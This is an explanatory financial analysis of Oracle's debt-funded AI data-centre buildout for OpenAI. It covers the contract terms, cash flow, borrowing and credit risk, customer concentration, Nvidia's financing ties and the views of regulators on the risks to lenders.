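One of the largest of those purchases is OpenAI's agreement to rent computing power from Oracle, an American software company best known for the databases in which banks and other large firms keep their records. Oracle came late to cloud computing, and its revenue in the financial year to May 2026 was $67.4 billion, about a fifth of Microsoft's. It is nonetheless building some of the world's biggest AI data centres, largely for OpenAI and largely with borrowed money.

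### The contract and the companies behind it

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The data centres would draw 4.5 gigawatts. At the industry's usual $40 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $180 billion to $225 billion to build and equip.

Developers such as Crusoe and Vantage borrow from banks and investment funds, build the data centres and lease them to Oracle. Oracle fills them with chips, mostly from Nvidia, and rents the computers to OpenAI. Oracle therefore needs OpenAI's payments to cover its chips, its rent and the interest on its own debt, and the developers use Oracle's rent to repay their lenders.

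Oracle's data-centre leases last longer than its customer contracts. In December 2025 it disclosed that it had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and lasting 15 to 19 years. If Oracle leases a hall for 15 years at $1 billion a year, a customer on a five-year contract covers the first $5 billion, and Oracle has to find someone to cover the other $10 billion.

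Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Oracle's September earnings call (2026). Oracle expected to start receiving Nvidia's newest computers at a second Texas site, in Shackelford County, within weeks of late November. Analysts have worried about delays at sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said neither site would affect results in the current financial year, although Oracle was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico, where it plans to generate electricity on site with fuel cells.

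OpenAI has changed its plans in 2026, but its contract with Oracle appears to be intact. In February it told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In March Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a planned expansion at Abilene. Oracle replied that the 4.5 gigawatts in the contract were unaffected. Dubitsky (2026) estimates in *AI Patient Zero* that OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. That is about $299 billion, almost exactly the size of the original deal.

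### How Oracle is paying

Oracle (2026) reported capex of $28.5 billion in the quarter to August, more than triple the figure a year earlier. For at least five quarters, it has spent more cash than it brought in.

| Quarter ending | Backlog | Capex | Free cash flow | Free cash flow without customers' advance payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | $8.5 billion | –$0.4 billion | –$0.4 billion |
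| November 2025 | $523 billion | $12.0 billion | –$10.0 billion | –$10.0 billion |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | $18.6 billion | –$11.5 billion | –$11.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | $16.5 billion | –$1.9 billion | –$6.5 billion |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | $28.5 billion | –$5.4 billion | –$16.8 billion |

The last column leaves out money that customers paid long in advance, which accountants treat partly as a loan to Oracle. These payments began in the spring of 2026 and reached $11.4 billion in the latest quarter. They are real cash and move some of the risk to the customer, but Oracle must later supply the computing power without receiving any more money for it. Without these payments, the latest quarter would have been the worst of the five.

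Under Oracle's newest large contracts, customers either pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the quarter to August and said they would not require it to raise more capital. Most of its backlog predates this arrangement.

Oracle owed $125.3 billion in loans and bonds at the end of August. Interest cost $1.4 billion in the quarter, 55 percent more than a year earlier and about a fifth of operating profit. Oracle announced in February that it would raise up to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders, and it collected $30 billion within days. It sold another $20 billion of shares over the summer and raised a further $20 billion in November, half of it debt. In total, it raised at least $70 billion in one year, more than its annual revenue.

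On 28 October Oracle told investors that the November sale would be the last it needed until 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. According to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), Oracle expects capex to peak in financial years 2027 and 2028. It also expects free cash flow to turn positive between December 2027 and May 2028 and reach at least $30 billion the year after. Analysts had expected free cash flow to still be negative by then. Oracle's shares rose almost 11 percent that day, after falling about a third since January.

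Doubts about Oracle's funding returned within weeks. On 20 November Oracle said that it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract, and that any reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle did not identify the reports. The funding includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend Oracle money or let it pay later. Oracle described its continuing talks with suppliers as optional extras.

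The credit-rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB–, the lowest grade that still counts as a safe investment. Dubitsky reports that in mid-November insurance against an Oracle default cost about 3 percent of the insured amount a year, up from under 0.6 percent a year earlier. If bondholders would recover 40 percent after a default, that price corresponds to roughly a 5 percent chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because the insurance sellers want a profit. Dubitsky has predicted since December 2025 that Oracle would lose its investment grade. His estimate of Oracle's debt, 9.3 times its yearly earnings, is at the pessimistic end. Oracle promises to bring the ratio below 3.5 by the 2029 financial year.

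### One customer and the rest

The value of Oracle's backlog depends on the customers who signed the contracts, and Oracle has recently lost two of its other customers. *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft declined to renew a contract and has been switching off the computers it rented. *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says that Oracle cancelled a deal to lease about 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after pressure from the Trump administration.

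Oracle can probably rent those computers to someone else for now. Magouyrk said that every chip whose contract ended in the quarter to August went to a new or returning customer at a price 20 percent higher than before, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. This is some of the best evidence that AI chips can earn money for longer than the two or three years Michael Burry estimates, though it comes from a period of shortage, when Oracle's customers were using 97.9 percent of its AI chips.

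OpenAI matters far more to Oracle than Microsoft or Tencent does because it accounts for a much larger share of Oracle's business. A cloud company with 100 customers that each provide 1 percent of its revenue loses 5 percent if five of them fail. Oracle cannot spread its risk in this way, and it has had to build data centres in places and sizes that suit one company. Its backlog does include other strong customers, and Oracle named Meta and Nvidia among those that signed new contracts in late 2025.

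### Whether OpenAI can pay

Three hundred billion dollars over five years averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. That was roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

OpenAI also spends about twice what it earns. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If computing took up 60 percent of revenue, OpenAI would need about $100 billion a year to pay Oracle's average bill and no other computing costs. At last year's rate of growth, it would reach that revenue in about eight months. If revenue stayed flat, it would have to keep raising the difference from investors.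 Oracle's bill will probably start well below the average and rise as the sites open, which gives OpenAI some time.

Investors have so far been willing to fund OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in the spring of 2026, although part of the money depended on conditions. The full amount would cover losses at the third-quarter rate for a little under three years, or less if OpenAI's payments to Oracle grew faster than its sales.

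Anthropic has grown faster. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026, and it took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. But when a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic records everything the customer pays as revenue, whereas OpenAI's $50 billion excludes part of what its partners collect. Axios reported in October that an earlier OpenAI figure of $70 billion had used Anthropic's method, so OpenAI's revenue would be higher than $50 billion if counted the same way.

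Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. The price dropped below $83 within a week but had risen to about 45 percent above it by 4 December. Anthropic pays no interest on shareholders' money and never has to repay it, so it could survive a bad year that would bankrupt a company with the same commitments and a large debt. This helps Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to Anthropic, while Oracle's fortunes depend on OpenAI.

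### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Many of the companies that sell to the AI labs also own shares in them. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank provided most of the money OpenAI raised in 2026, including $30 billion from Nvidia. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Azure. The chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to a tenth of AMD for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips.

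Some of this money returns to the company that provided it. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also an Oracle customer. But the amounts are small compared with Nvidia's sales, which were about $116 billion in the quarter to October. Even if all of the $30 billion came back as chip orders, it would account for only about 26% of that quarter's sales.

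Guarantees are harder to judge, because Nvidia pays nothing unless a borrower defaults. It has guaranteed some of the loans that AI start-ups use to buy its chips. Suppose a start-up borrows $100 million, spends it on chips, repays $20 million and fails. If the lender sells the chips for $40 million, Nvidia has to pay the remaining $40 million. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of a chip's price as gross profit, so it would still be $35 million ahead on that sale. The larger danger is to its future revenue. Start-ups are most likely to fail when there is a surplus of computing power, and Nvidia would then be paying out on guarantees while its other customers cut their orders. Investors who had valued Nvidia on its sales growth would also learn that some of the buyers could never have borrowed the money on their own.

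### What shook confidence in Nvidia

Nvidia reported on 17 November that quarterly revenue had risen by 103 percent, but its shares lost about a quarter of their value that month. The US government has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, over possible breaches of its ban on selling advanced chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The SEC was already looking into whether Nvidia had misled investors about chips reaching China. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) recounts that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had reportedly questioned the company's loan guarantees internally that spring, asking how it chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. On the November earnings call she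 promised to be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) describes the inquiry as early-stage, and the SEC has not accused Nvidia of anything. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School told Estrada that the financing makes it harder to tell how many chips customers would buy without Nvidia's help. Her concern is narrower than fraud but matters more to anyone building data centres, because it is about demand.

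The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, with President Trump's support, and Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*, reports that the shares rose 30 percent when trading opened. A jump that large suggests that his absence caused much of the earlier fall. *Nvidia: Comeback-Euphorie verpufft* (2026), a German market report, attributes the renewed selling two days later to doubts about the return on AI spending. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) puts the month's loss through 28 November at 26 percent. Huang had been back for almost a week by then, so his absence cannot explain the remaining loss.

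### Data centres that belong to separate companies

A company can also build with borrowed money without showing the debt in its own accounts. In October 2025 Meta moved its Louisiana data centre into a new company. Funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, own 80 percent of it. The new company raised about $27 billion, mostly by selling bonds, and the investment manager Pimco bought the largest share. Meta rents the data centre and leaves the debt off its balance sheet on the grounds that it does not control the new company.

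Meta can leave after four years, so to reassure bondholders it promised that if it moves out during the first 16 years and the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay the difference, up to a limit. If the agreed amount were $20 billion and the buildings would sell for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Meta therefore still bears most of the risk that the data centre will lose value, although the bonds appear in someone else's accounts. S&P rated the bonds A+, slightly below Meta's own rating. Meta is also using a separate company for its Texas project.

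Reported debt understates what the big technology companies owe, because it leaves out commitments such as Alphabet's $98.5 billion of guarantees and Oracle's leases that have yet to begin.

### Who loses if OpenAI does not pay

Oracle could manage late payment from OpenAI at first. The average bill is $15 billion a quarter, and Oracle had $36 billion in cash at the end of August. It could wait two quarters, but that would use up most of its cash while it still had chips to buy. Its credit rating could then be cut again, and some funds have to sell bonds that lose their investment grade.

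| Who | What they have put in | If OpenAI stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | Money for shares | They lose first, and may lose everything |
| Oracle | Chips, long leases and its own borrowing | It loses the rent from OpenAI and still owes its landlords and lenders |
| Developers that own the buildings | Some of their own money and large loans | Oracle still owes them rent, so they lose only if Oracle fails too |
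| Banks and funds that lent to the developers | Loans secured on the buildings | They are safe while Oracle pays, and after that must find a new tenant or sell |
| Nvidia | Chips already sold | It keeps the money, but loses future orders and may have to honour guarantees |

The loss would therefore fall mainly on Oracle. If OpenAI stopped paying when the bill was $60 billion a year, and Oracle found new customers for 80 percent of the computers at 70 percent of the price, Oracle would collect about $34 billion a year. The $26 billion shortfall is roughly equal to its entire operating profit at the current annual rate. Oracle expects to earn much more by then, but much of the increase is supposed to come from OpenAI.

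Oracle's chances of finding those customers would depend on why OpenAI failed. If users had moved to Claude or Gemini, Anthropic and Google would need more computing power and might well take over the sites. If demand for AI had disappointed everywhere, Oracle would be looking for tenants at the same time as every other cloud company.

Some lenders already have paper losses. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for the New Mexico site was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, so a bank that sold its share would lose about a tenth of what it lent. Banks that cannot sell such loans without a loss have less room to make new ones. The next developer then pays more to borrow, or does not build, even if every existing tenant still pays its rent.

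### How official bodies judge the danger to lenders

In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the big technology companies' own cash, mostly as debt. It warned that as lenders became more involved, a fall in AI companies' share prices would be more likely to cause losses on loans as well.

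*Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, found that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. The total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. AI companies were paying about the same interest as the funds' other borrowers, even though shareholders were pricing them for extraordinary growth, which is risky to depend on. The bank's economists reasoned that either lenders were charging too little for the risk or shareholders were expecting too much.

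In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter lending, would take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth. That would be a serious slowdown but much milder than the 2008 crisis. The estimate came before Oracle's downgrade and most of the year's borrowing.

Lenders reply that they lend against signed contracts, often with tenants that are among the world's richest companies. In the telecoms boom they lent to newcomers such as Global Crossing, which had neither signed contracts nor rich tenants. This is a good answer for the Louisiana bonds, since Meta earned $13 billion of operating profit in one poor quarter and has promised to make up a shortfall. It also applies to Oracle's newest contracts, in which the customer pays for the chips up front.

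It is much less convincing for the rest of Oracle's backlog. Oracle is profitable, with old and loyal software customers, and its software support still brings in almost $5 billion a quarter. That would comfortably cover the interest on its present debt, but not hundreds of billions of dollars of leases and equipment as well if the computers stood idle. A lender to the New Mexico site is relying on Oracle, which is relying on OpenAI to roughly double its revenue.
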